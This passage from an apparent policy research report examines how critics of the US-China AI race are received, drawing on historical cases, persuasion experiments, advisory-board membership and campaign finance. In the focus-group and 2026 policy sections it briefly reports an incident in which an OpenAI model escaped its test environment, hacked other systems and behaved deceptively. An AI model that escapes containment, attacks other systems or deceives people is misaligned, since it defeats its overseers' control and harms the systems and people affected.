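| SDI critics, 1985-87 | Mixed | High | High | Poor | Funding threat, real debate |
| Woodruff, 1983-87 | High | High | Low at first | Poor | Lost position, partial redress |
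| Sakharov, 1961-80 | High until 1968 | High | High from 1968 | Poor | Lost secret work, then exile |
| Soviet scientists, 1985-88 | High | Falling | Mixed | Close | Test pause, missile concessions |

Timing and fit with what a leader already wanted seem to explain whether warnings succeeded better than perceived rivalry does. Scientists made much the same case against missile defence in 1969 and 1972, but by 1972 Nixon wanted an agreement with Moscow. Perceived rivalry was high in nearly every case, including those where warnings succeeded. Rivalry did matter in one respect, since leaders were more willing to accept restraint when they could check on the rival, as with tests in the atmosphere, or did not need the rival's cooperation, as with biological weapons.

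Insiders were better placed to persuade leaders, but they also had posts and security clearances to lose. Penalties often came after publicity, but Woodruff lost his position before his complaint became public, and Parnas spoke out without losing his career. These cases offer little evidence on whether a critic's apparent financial interest mattered, because most of the critics had little to gain.

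Ten cases cannot settle the question. The table's four explanatory factors allow sixteen combinations even if each factor is only present or absent, and several cases share the same combination. The cases also overlap, because many of the scientists who advised on testing later opposed missile defence. All ten are famous, and hindsight influences the ratings of leaders' aims. The science advisory committee's full membership from 1957 to 1973 would make a fairer sample.

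## Experiments: what makes audiences discount a critic

Critics in the historical cases differed in several ways at once, so nobody can tell how the Senate would have treated Pauling if he had campaigned more quietly, or what would have happened to Oppenheimer without his Communist friends. Experiments can separate these factors by giving randomly assigned groups the same message, changing one fact about the speaker or the situation, and comparing the responses. But most participants are students or members of online panels who read a few sentences on a subject they may not care about. They have no programme to defend and no power to punish the speaker.

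### Accusations of a financial interest

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared the damage done by attacking motives with the damage done by attacking evidence. They ran the same experiment on 439 American college students and then on 199 adults from an online panel. Each participant rated 12 scientific claims, along with 12 filler items that hid the study's purpose, on a six-point scale from strongly in favour to strongly opposed. Six of the claims stood alone, and the other six were each followed by a sentence of criticism.

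One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some participants then read that the scientist's study had no control group, while others read that the manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for more than eight years.

The table shows how far each criticism moved the average rating towards opposition, compared with the same claim on its own. The figures in brackets are effect sizes (Cohen's d), which divide the shift by the spread of the scores. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

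| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The scientist had a financial interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| The scientist's university had low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
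| Colleagues thought the scientist was sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

A financial interest lowered belief about as much as a flaw in the research, contrary to Barnes and colleagues' prediction that criticising the evidence would do more damage than criticising the person. Among the adults, the financial interest lowered belief more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also reacted no more strongly to fabricated data, which discredits both the scientist and the study, than to an honest mistake in the design.

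The last two rows fit poorly with the Bayesian account of how listeners treat a speaker's interests. A listener who applied Bayes' rule would also discount a careless scientist, because careless work produces more false alarms, but participants hardly did so. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people judge honesty separately from ability, and that doubts about honesty damage trust more. If that is right, being accused of having something to sell would hurt a critic of the race more than being called unqualified. However, the accusations of incompetence were rather mild, and a harsher one might have had more effect.

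Real motive attacks may damage credibility less than these figures suggest. The researchers chose unfamiliar or invented claims, so participants had no prior opinions about them. The researchers presented the financial interest as a fact and gave the scientist no chance to reply, whereas an accusation against a real critic is often a guess. Officials can also ask their staff to check the evidence. Barnes and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists rated the quality of a researcher's methods as much more important to credibility than the funding source. This might mean that experts resist motive attacks better, or only that they believe they do.

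### Speaking against one's own interest

In the opposite case, the message appears to hurt the speaker. In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), the American psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had students read a politician's pro-environment speech. Some expected that position because they had learned that the politician had an environmentalist background or was addressing environmentalists. Others had learned that his background or audience was pro-business. The same speech persuaded readers more when it contradicted their expectations, and they considered the speaker less biased. Readers could attribute an expected message to the speaker's sympathies or his wish to please the audience, but the facts were a more plausible explanation for a surprising one.

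An AI executive who warns that the technology is dangerous should benefit from this effect, since most companies don't advertise the harm their products might do. Opponents can remove the benefit by arguing that alarm makes the product sound powerful or invites rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. The warning then looks like what an executive would be expected to say. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that companies using fear as marketing would not discourage their employees from discussing the same risks. It is unclear whether audiences accept that reply.

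Message tests suggest that some audiences don't trust AI executives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a script. In the first round, they heard an argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

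For the second round, the researchers replaced the three names with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it. Many were horrified, and risks that had seemed like fearmongering now seemed plausible. This fits the idea that listeners discount testimony more than evidence they can judge for themselves. But Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, gave no figures for the change, and made other changes to the script at the same time, including an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The groups also heard only about executives, so the same warning from a professor might have left conservatives just as unmoved.

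Conservatives in both rounds preferred specific rules to regulation in general. Some of the men objected to the United States restraining itself alone because they worried that nothing would bind China, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

### Scientists who recommend a policy

Scientists sometimes avoid recommending policies because they fear that the public will stop trusting them. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy has this effect in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). According to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, in the summer of 2014 they asked participants to read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from plain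 information to support for a particular policy. Participants then rated his credibility.

The experiment used a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. It did not fall when he discussed policy options, urged people to act, or recommended limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. The posts did not significantly change trust in climate scientists as a group.

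With six versions, about 200 people would have seen each post. An experiment of that size can reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so it might have missed a smaller loss of credibility. The nuclear result also shows that the policy matters. A call to slow AI could affect credibility as the proposal for carbon limits did or as the one for nuclear power did, depending on how controversial the audience finds it. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomes the findings but warns scientists not to treat them as permission to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

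Advisers who advocate publicly may lose officials' trust even if the public does not mind. The scientists who testified against Nixon's missile defence and airliner programmes lost their committee partly because the White House wanted advisers who kept their disagreements private, and doubts about their scientific credibility had little to do with it.

### Insiders, outsiders and conflict with a rival

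People usually take criticism of their group better from a fellow member than from an outsider, even when the criticism is the same. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect, and *Moderators of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect*, a thesis, describes it as well established. The name comes from work by the Australian psychologist Matthew Hornsey with Tina Oppes and Alicia Svensson (2002). They gave Australians critical comments about Australians, attributed either to another Australian or to a foreigner. Participants were less offended and agreed more when they believed the critic was Australian.

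In later experiments with Armin Imani (2004), Hornsey found that knowing a group well did not help outsiders who criticized it. Foreigners with long experience of Australia did no better than those with none. Insiders did better because people assumed they cared about the group and meant to be constructive. A loyalty attack targets this assumption. An attacker who says that an American critic serves China invites other Americans to treat the critic as a foreigner, and the critic's expertise may then be little protection.

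Critics from inside a group might lose their advantage over outside critics when the group is in conflict with another. *United we stand* (Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois, 2010) examined this possibility. It is the closest experimental test of whether a rival changes how people hear a warning. The historical cases are little help on this question because they offer almost no periods of low rivalry for comparison.

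The participants were Muslims in Indonesia, where Muslims and Christians had fought each other in several regions a few years earlier. They read criticism of Muslims, which the researchers attributed either to a Muslim or to a Christian. The researchers also varied how prominent the conflict between the two religions was in participants' minds. The experiment therefore had four conditions:

| | Conflict not prominent | Conflict prominent |
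|---|---|---|
| Muslim critic | Insider in calmer conditions | Insider during conflict |
| Christian critic | Outsider in calmer conditions | Outsider during conflict |

The difference between the rows in the first column is the insider's usual advantage, and the difference in the second is the advantage when people are thinking about the conflict. The Muslim critic had the usual advantage when the conflict was in the background and lost it when the conflict was prominent. A bad mood caused by the conflict would not explain this, because it would have hurt both critics equally and left the gap between them unchanged. The title hints at the explanation, which is that a group in conflict unites and treats criticism from its own members as a breach of that unity.

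This supports the prediction that rivalry makes audiences less receptive to domestic critics. An American scientist who objects to racing China may start with an advantage over a Chinese scientist who makes the same objection, but could lose it as the contest becomes more prominent. Race framing would then hurt critics even if nobody attacked them personally.

Officials in Washington may react very differently from the participants in Indonesia. The participants were thinking about a conflict in which people had been killed, and the criticism concerned their religious community, which may matter more to them than a technology policy matters to an official. They also judged a stranger's comments, whereas ministers often know the scientists who advise them. This is also a single experiment, and nobody seems to have repeated it with AI as the subject.

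### Resentment of people who refuse

Colleagues can resent a critic for a reason unrelated to rivals. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008), by Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez, reports four studies with students in the United States and calls such critics "moral rebels". In one study, participants had to pick the most likely culprit from three burglary suspects. The researchers had arranged the evidence to point to the only Black suspect. Participants then evaluated another student who had either completed the task or refused because it seemed racist.

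Students who had completed the task themselves liked the refuser less than the student who had gone along with it, while students who had only watched preferred the refuser. Another study in the series found the same reversal when the task was to give a speech participants disagreed with. Those who had done the task resented the refuser largely because they felt the refuser would look down on them. The resentment faded when participants first wrote about a quality or value they were proud of in themselves, presumably because this made the implied reproach less painful.

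People who build powerful AI because they think a competitor would otherwise do it are like the students who completed the task. When a colleague resigns in protest, they may hear an accusation even if the resignation letter contains none. Outsiders can admire the same person, so the public and the employer could react in opposite ways without either learning anything new about the danger. A critic who acknowledges that decent people work in the laboratories might provoke less hostility.

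The studies measured liking, not whether people who refuse are dismissed or lose their clearance. Managers also have other reasons to object to a refusal, such as needing someone else to do the work. The students had no salary at stake and had first seen the task only minutes earlier. A person who has spent ten years on a programme might feel the reproach more strongly, or might have settled the moral question long ago.

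### Why hawks can propose peace

The argument about unexpected messages also applies to politicians. A hawk generally favours military strength and a hard line with rivals, and a dove favours conciliation. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the saying that only Nixon could go to China in a series of survey experiments. They described leaders with hawkish or dovish reputations and found that hawks were in a better position domestically to begin reconciling with a foreign enemy.

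Voters were more confident that conciliation was wise when a hawk chose it than when a dove did, and they were more likely to see the hawk as a moderate. A dove would propose talks in any circumstances, so voters learn little from the proposal about whether the rival can be trusted.

Critics of the race have the same problem as dovish leaders, who are expected to favor peace. A call for an agreement with Beijing is less informative from a lifelong peace campaigner than from someone who has argued for restricting China's access to advanced chips. Amodei has argued for such restrictions, which may give his calls for a slowdown more weight with hawkish officials, although his position as head of an AI company counts against him. No experiment has compared these two effects, and Mattes and Weeks studied leaders, who can deliver an agreement, whereas a critic can only recommend one.

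In a later paper, *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (2022), Mattes and Weeks argue that hawks who make peaceful gestures can face a disadvantage with the adversary that offsets their advantage at home. Beijing may therefore find it hardest to believe the person best able to persuade Congress to accept a joint pause.

### Tests of race-with-China messages

It is hard to find a randomised experiment from 2023 to 2026 that shows some people a message about racing China and then measures support for regulating or pausing AI. The nearest thing is older. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019, came out of a survey of 2,000 American adults the year before. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles:

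- The nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms-race article said that the competition could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

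Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States gave up some advantages.

Most of the articles made little difference, but the arms-race article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, according to GovAI's figures. The nationalist article did not noticeably increase support for investment or reduce support for cooperation.

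This is weak evidence against the idea that race framing easily turns the public against restraint. However, the control group had also read about an arms race with China, so the experiment tested only the effect of additional race framing. Many participants may also have been worried about China before the experiment. In another part of the survey, 52 per cent of those asked about China rated its AI research as above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 per cent of those asked about the United States.

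The two warnings about war produced different results, but they differed in both speaker and wording, so the experiment cannot show whether people responded to Musk, to the emphasis on danger, or to something missing from Hawking's appeal. Because there were several comparisons, one significant result could also be due to chance. Readers of the successful article were more likely to see investment and cooperation as mutually exclusive, though many participants in the survey as a whole did not. GovAI concludes that a warning about an arms race has to explain the trade-off.

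In a later, undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 66 per cent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 per cent preferred policies that allow it. The group then asked respondents about the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI, and asked for their preference again. Support for limits fell to 50 per cent, and support for the fastest possible development rose to 33 per cent.

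About one person in seven changed their answer after the China questions, but everyone was asked those questions, so there was no control group to show how many would have changed anyway. Participants could probably guess from the second question what the pollster wanted. Even so, limits remained more popular than speed after a prompt that seemed designed to weaken support for them.

Newer message tests suggest something similar but are not conclusive. In an October 2026 post that Zvi quotes, the Democratic pollster David Shor wrote that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI, even after a prompt about the risk from China. Shor gave no figures for the China comparison and did not describe its design. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz 2026) also reports majority support for stricter rules, but it used an ordinary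 poll that presented every respondent with the same trade-off.

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), from Shor's firm Blue Rose Research, combines randomised experiments on more than a thousand videos and measures how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos with populist messages about AI did better than those on other topics. This result may help a campaign, but it does not show whether a warning about China lowers support for regulation.

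In the same report's question about competition, 58 per cent of respondents said the government's priority should be to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even at the cost of company profits. Only 20 per cent chose incentives to help America outcompete the rest of the world, even if companies profited while eliminating American jobs. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favours technological innovation, calls this a false choice. The criticism has merit, because the question tied job losses to the race message and gave respondents no way to reject them separately. ITIF also calls the survey a Democratic messaging document. This attacks the motives behind the survey, but ITIF also makes specific objections that readers can check.

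Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested messages about AI without the speakers' names by showing almost 6,200 Americans quotations in random order. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said that the country must "do everything we can to help our companies win", partly by removing red tape. Nationally, 35 per cent agreed and 21 per cent disagreed. Pope Leo's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment won 60 per cent agreement. The quotations differed in far more than their attitude to competition, so the gap in agreement cannot be attributed to that alone. The researchers also did not show the same words with the names attached, so they could not measure how much naming Sacks or the Pope would have changed agreement.

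Toscano and Stone ran a randomised experiment in which they varied a candidate's party and one position on AI. The positions concerned harm to children, state regulation and power for data centres, but not China.

Messages can change opinion on AI regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects, and the positive ones lowered support for regulation. A similar experiment using messages about a technology race would be fairly cheap to run.

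### Messages about China and cooperation

Experiments that measure other outcomes give mixed results on the effects of rivalry. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* reports a preregistered test of messages about the threat from China. Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction on foreign policy, whoever delivered the message. This contradicts suggestive evidence from the political scientist Rachel Myrick (2021) that hearing Trump describe the threat drove the parties further apart. In both studies, the threat did not make Democrats and Republicans like each other better.

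The messenger mattered little in this experiment, which makes it a counterexample to the studies of motives and group membership. People may rely less on the speaker when a message is familiar, and most Americans have heard many warnings about China. A warning that the race itself is dangerous is less familiar, so the speaker may matter more. This is a guess, since the experiment did not compare the two kinds of warning.

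A vivid danger can also make cooperation seem more likely. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an experiment posted on an online forum, some participants read a scenario in which advisers recommended a military strike in response to an AI threat, and 38 per cent of them authorised it. Those who read the scenario put the probability that the United States and China would robustly pause AI development within a century at 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the control group. The combined result for four kinds of cooperation was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). It concerned what participants expected, which may differ from what they wanted.

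Support for joint control may be fairly strong when people are not given a scenario. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including China and the United States, in which people chose between policies whose features varied at random, to show how much each feature mattered to them. Participants tended to prefer international collaboration to national authority over AI. But they did not have to weigh that preference against a warning that the rival might cheat.

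### Experiments on the policy community

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments that researchers had run on both elites and the public, and found that the two groups usually respond to treatments in similar ways. Experiments on ordinary citizens are therefore a reasonable starting point for understanding how officials react, but Kertzer's comparison doesn't cover cases where an official's own budget or career is at stake.

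*Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested a rivalry cue on people much closer to power. The first sample was 1,249 current and former US officials, think-tank specialists and scholars of international relations. Each read about a hypothetical research proposal to the National Science Foundation. The proposal had passed peer review, and the work was neither classified nor subject to export controls. The researchers varied the scientific field and whether the American team's partners were in Germany or China.

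| Decision by the policy community | Partners in Germany | Partners in China |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | 68.2% | 27.6% |
| Fund with conditions | 29.6% | 59.8% |
| Reject | 2.3% | 12.6% |

Naming a Chinese partner reduced unconditional support by about 40 percentage points, a very large effect for changing one country's name. The drop was similar in all four fields, from batteries to environmental science. Most people who withheld full support wanted safeguards and did not reject the proposal.

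The experiment is relevant to critics who work with Chinese colleagues, as the researchers on Sanders's panel did. If officials treat a warning as they treat a grant application, a Chinese co-author would make them more cautious, and a proposal with safeguards such as inspection would have a better chance than one that only asks for trust. But funding a project creates risks that listening to an argument does not, so an official might reasonably check a laboratory for military connections before paying for its work and still give its safety research a fair reading. The experiment also compared China with Germany, a close ally, so it cannot show how China compares with a neutral country.

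Scientists reacted similarly, though less strongly. Among 7,154 researchers based in the United States, 47.5 per cent would fund the German collaboration without conditions and 29.7 per cent would fund the Chinese one. Only about 4.5 per cent of those invited completed the survey, so the sample may not be typical even after weighting. Furnas and colleagues found much the same pattern among scientists who had worked with colleagues in China and those who had not, which suggests that working with them does little to remove the suspicion.

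## Records of access and money: who advises, who is consulted, who pays

Attendance lists and campaign filings show whom officials met and who financed their elections, whereas experiments show how officials respond to an invented proposal. The lists and filings also cover people whose cases never became famous. They can show who was absent from a meeting, but they seldom include the reason.

### Seats on three advisory bodies

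In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine private "AI Insight Forums" to prepare for legislation. Fortune (2023) put the total number of guests at 165. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists the names and posts of those who filled the 143 places at the second to ninth forums.

The table sorts those places alongside two later bodies: the AI Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2024, and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Federal News Network listed the board's members, and the table uses the 13 council members named in The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

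Each person is sorted by the post listed for them. Industry includes investors, consultancies, law firms and trade associations, and civil society includes unions, think tanks, charities and professional bodies. A known critic is someone who had publicly asked AI developers to pause or stop, or who led an organisation associated with that demand. The last column overlaps with the others.

| Body | Places | Industry | Academia | Civil society | Government and other | Known critics |
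|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate forums two to nine, 2023 | 143 | 59 | 21 | 57 | 6 | 4 |
| Homeland Security board, 2024 | 22 | 13 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| President's Council, March 2026 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four critics at the forums were Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon. Tegmark helped write the March 2023 pause letter, and Bengio and Russell, both computer scientists, signed it. Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide halt. Elon Musk, who also signed the letter, attended the first forum, so at least five of the 165 guests, or 3 per cent, were critics. Other guests may have signed too, since the letter had nearly 34,000 signatures by then. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, counts as civil society because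 he represented a think tank he chairs.

Industry's share of places rose from 41 per cent at the forums to 59 per cent on the Homeland Security board and 92 per cent on the President's Council. Under Biden, 20 of the council's 30 members belonged to the National Academies, the country's main scientific honour societies, according to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*. The only academic Trump appointed in March was the physicist John Martinis.

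The zeros in the last column are much weaker evidence. Suppose critics make up 3 per cent of the people a president might consider, as they did of the forum guests. A random choice of 13 of those people would include no critics about two times in three, and a random choice of 22 would include none about half the time. If critics were instead as common as at the forum on extreme risks, where they were three of the 17 guests, a random choice of 13 people would include none only about 8 per cent of the time. Nobody knows which comparison is right, and presidents do not choose advisers at random.

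Trump also left out people who were not campaigning against the race. Neither Musk nor Sam Altman was among the appointees, and the council can have up to 24 members (Fortune, 2026). Outside AI, the government has dismissed hundreds of expert advisers since Trump took office, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026). Under Martin's double standard test, a critic who is left off a council along with most scientists and two of the best-known AI executives has little basis for claiming that the warning was the reason.

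Civil society seats also tended to go to people officials already knew. At least four of the five civil society members of the Homeland Security board had spoken at the Senate forums. A critic without those connections could fail to get a seat even if no one objected to their views.

The critics who did get into the Senate forums received a serious hearing. Schumer opened the eighth forum, on extreme risks, by asking all the guests to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Participants told Miller that the group quickly rejected a suggestion that warnings about AI were an attempt at regulatory capture. Russell noticed that the guests who put the risk at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

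But only two senators besides the four hosts came to any part of this exchange, compared with more than 65 at the first forum, where the guests included Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. The ninth forum, held the same day, was about national security, and none of the four critics took part. Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words. Most of the industry guests asked for more public money to speed up military AI. Competition with China had also come up that morning at the eighth forum, so the critics had some chance to discuss it with the hosts.

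That November, Schumer said legislation was months away. Almost three years later, the country was further from governing AI than it had been, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. A shortage of seats for critics cannot fully explain this, because everyone at the first forum, including the executives, had raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI.

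### Public comments on AI rules

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and received more than 10,000 comments. Transformer found that OpenAI's comment mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a passage in which Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy decisions.

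The final plan, published that July, matched much of what OpenAI wanted. The company had asked for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. The plan promised the first two but did not address copyright. It also discouraged state AI rules and opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance.

This overlap does not show that the companies wrote the policy. In January 2025, before the comments arrived, Trump had called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, so the companies may have been repeating the government's own aims. The plan also backed research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which many safety researchers had wanted. Two comments out of more than 10,000 are a tiny sample, and both came from companies with an obvious interest.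 A proper test would record every request, including those from critics, and compare how often the plan granted each kind.

Bengio, a known critic who had signed the pause letter about two years earlier, chaired one of the expert groups that wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code tells developers how they can comply with parts of the AI Act. About a thousand people and organisations took part in the process, and chairing a group gave Bengio far more control over the text than submitting a written comment would have.

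### The Paris summit and the safety institutes

The first international AI summit, held in Britain in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. By the time governments met in Paris in February 2025, the name had changed to the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance warned there that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and accused authoritarian states of using AI for military power and propaganda. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

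Safety was no longer the main subject, but critics kept some official standing. Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report*, which 30 countries had backed and which appeared shortly before the Paris meeting so that delegates could use it. Governments had commissioned and received the warning but talked mostly about other subjects, which puts him somewhere near polite neglect on the ladder of reception.

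Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names indicate what the two governments wanted to emphasise, but are a poor guide to the staff's work. The British institute dropped some subjects, such as bias, but kept testing whether AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and later funded research into keeping AI systems under control.

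Turnover has been high at the American institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Chris Fall resigned as head in July 2026 after three months. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that no one had given a reason. Without a stated reason, his departure is not evidence that the government pushes out people who worry about AI.

### Safety-minded staff under Biden

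People who feared an AI catastrophe had considerable influence in Washington before 2025. Transformer traces much of it to Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks and backed by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation funded the RAND research institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

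Some of the officials behind the October 2022 limits on chip sales to China came from this network, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Transformer gets most of its money from the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, so its account does not come from an opponent of the network.

A foundation that pays the salaries of policy staff gains access that does not appear on any list of advisers, and most campaigners could not afford to do the same. Biden's 2023 executive order also required AI developers to share safety test results with the government, which many people worried about AI had wanted. Opponents of AI regulation can reasonably cite this history when critics complain of exclusion.

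However, the network often used its influence to try to win the race. Senior officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI could gain lasting dominance, and they tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Amodei promoted a similar strategy. Someone can worry about losing control of AI and still want the United States to stay ahead, so the number of safety-minded officials is a poor measure of how many critics of the race had influence. The chip controls may even have strengthened the race framing by giving each government a concrete reason to think the other was trying to hold it back.

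### The 2026 dispute over an executive order

*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, gives the clearest recent account of who influences the president. In spring 2026 a White House team spent months negotiating an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. David Sacks, who had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March to co-chair the President's Council, persuaded Trump to scrap the order in May. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told colleagues that Sacks had done so in a last-minute call.

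Wiles and Treasury Secretary Bessent were unhappy, and Trump later signed a weaker order at their urging. They and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, often pressed for more government scrutiny of AI. Officials had become alarmed in the spring when they realised Anthropic's Mythos model could be used to launch cyberattacks, and the Hugging Face incident in July added to their concern. In the months after the dispute, senior officials met almost daily to discuss the risks.

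White House officials also held regular calls with Altman and with executives at Anthropic, though neither company had a seat on the President's Council. Altman had repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million, so money may have helped OpenAI's access. Money is a less convincing explanation for the access of Anthropic, which was paying for political advocacy of stricter rules.

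A few months later Demis Hassabis of Google proposed an industry-funded body to set safety standards, modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. Many executives supported it. Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia told Trump in separate conversations that they opposed it, and he did not go ahead. The three men worried about who would choose the body's members and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could speak to the president directly, though only Zuckerberg and Huang were on the President's Council.

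A council seat may therefore result from closeness to the president rather than create it. If so, a critic given a seat would not necessarily gain the access that Sacks or Huang had. Bessent and Wiles held some of the most powerful positions in the government and still lost the main argument in May. The Journal's account relies on unnamed people, though, and officials who lost an argument might exaggerate their opponent's role. Trump has also wanted to accelerate AI throughout his term and may have needed little persuading.

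In late September Trump invited technology executives to lunch and to the signing of a voluntary safety agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic were included even though their heads had publicly called for slower development earlier that month. Only companies signed, so the arrangement gave critics who run AI companies, but not outside critics, a part in deciding how those companies supervise themselves. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute objected that the 308-word text lacked the specific guidelines on tests and reports that companies had accepted under Biden.

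### The rush of meetings in September 2026

Congress became much easier to reach that month. An Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause, and lawmakers were already worried about the Hugging Face incident. Nate Soares of MIRI had previously struggled to get their attention. He told New York magazine, in a passage Zvi quotes, that a meeting planned with one representative ended up drawing about six, who asked how much time was left and what they should do.

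A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI. Its five witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and prominent critic of the race, and the heads of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. One observer reported that the senators worried about falling behind China but thought they had to stop rogue AI even if that meant moving more slowly. One senator asked whether to ban AI systems from building their own successors. Zvi and the observer were both enthusiastic about the hearing, so their impressions of the mood are weaker evidence than the witness list.

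These meetings fit Kingdon's idea of a policy window. MIRI had been making much the same argument for years, but in September an accident and a resignation gave lawmakers a reason to ask about it. Some were prepared. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, had already convinced Representative Greg Casar. Better access had not yet produced a law, but the speed of the change suggests that many lawmakers had earlier been uninterested in the critics rather than trying to keep them out.

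### Who paid for the two campaign networks

Federal lobbying reports are a rough guide to money in this dispute, because a company reports its total spending for each quarter and a list of subjects, but not how much it spent on each one. Campaign filings are more exact. Both sides used super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

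Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. It had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Four people gave 99 per cent of the money. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each.

The committee's filing with the FEC (2026), the federal election regulator, shows $25 million received in the first three months of 2026, which leaves about $50 million for 2025. But the committee told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The larger total includes nonprofits, at least one of which does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot fully check it. Even if the figure was inflated, it could have frightened legislators.

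Public First, the rival network, supports stricter rules. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more. The side that wanted more regulation was probably not outspent in this contest.

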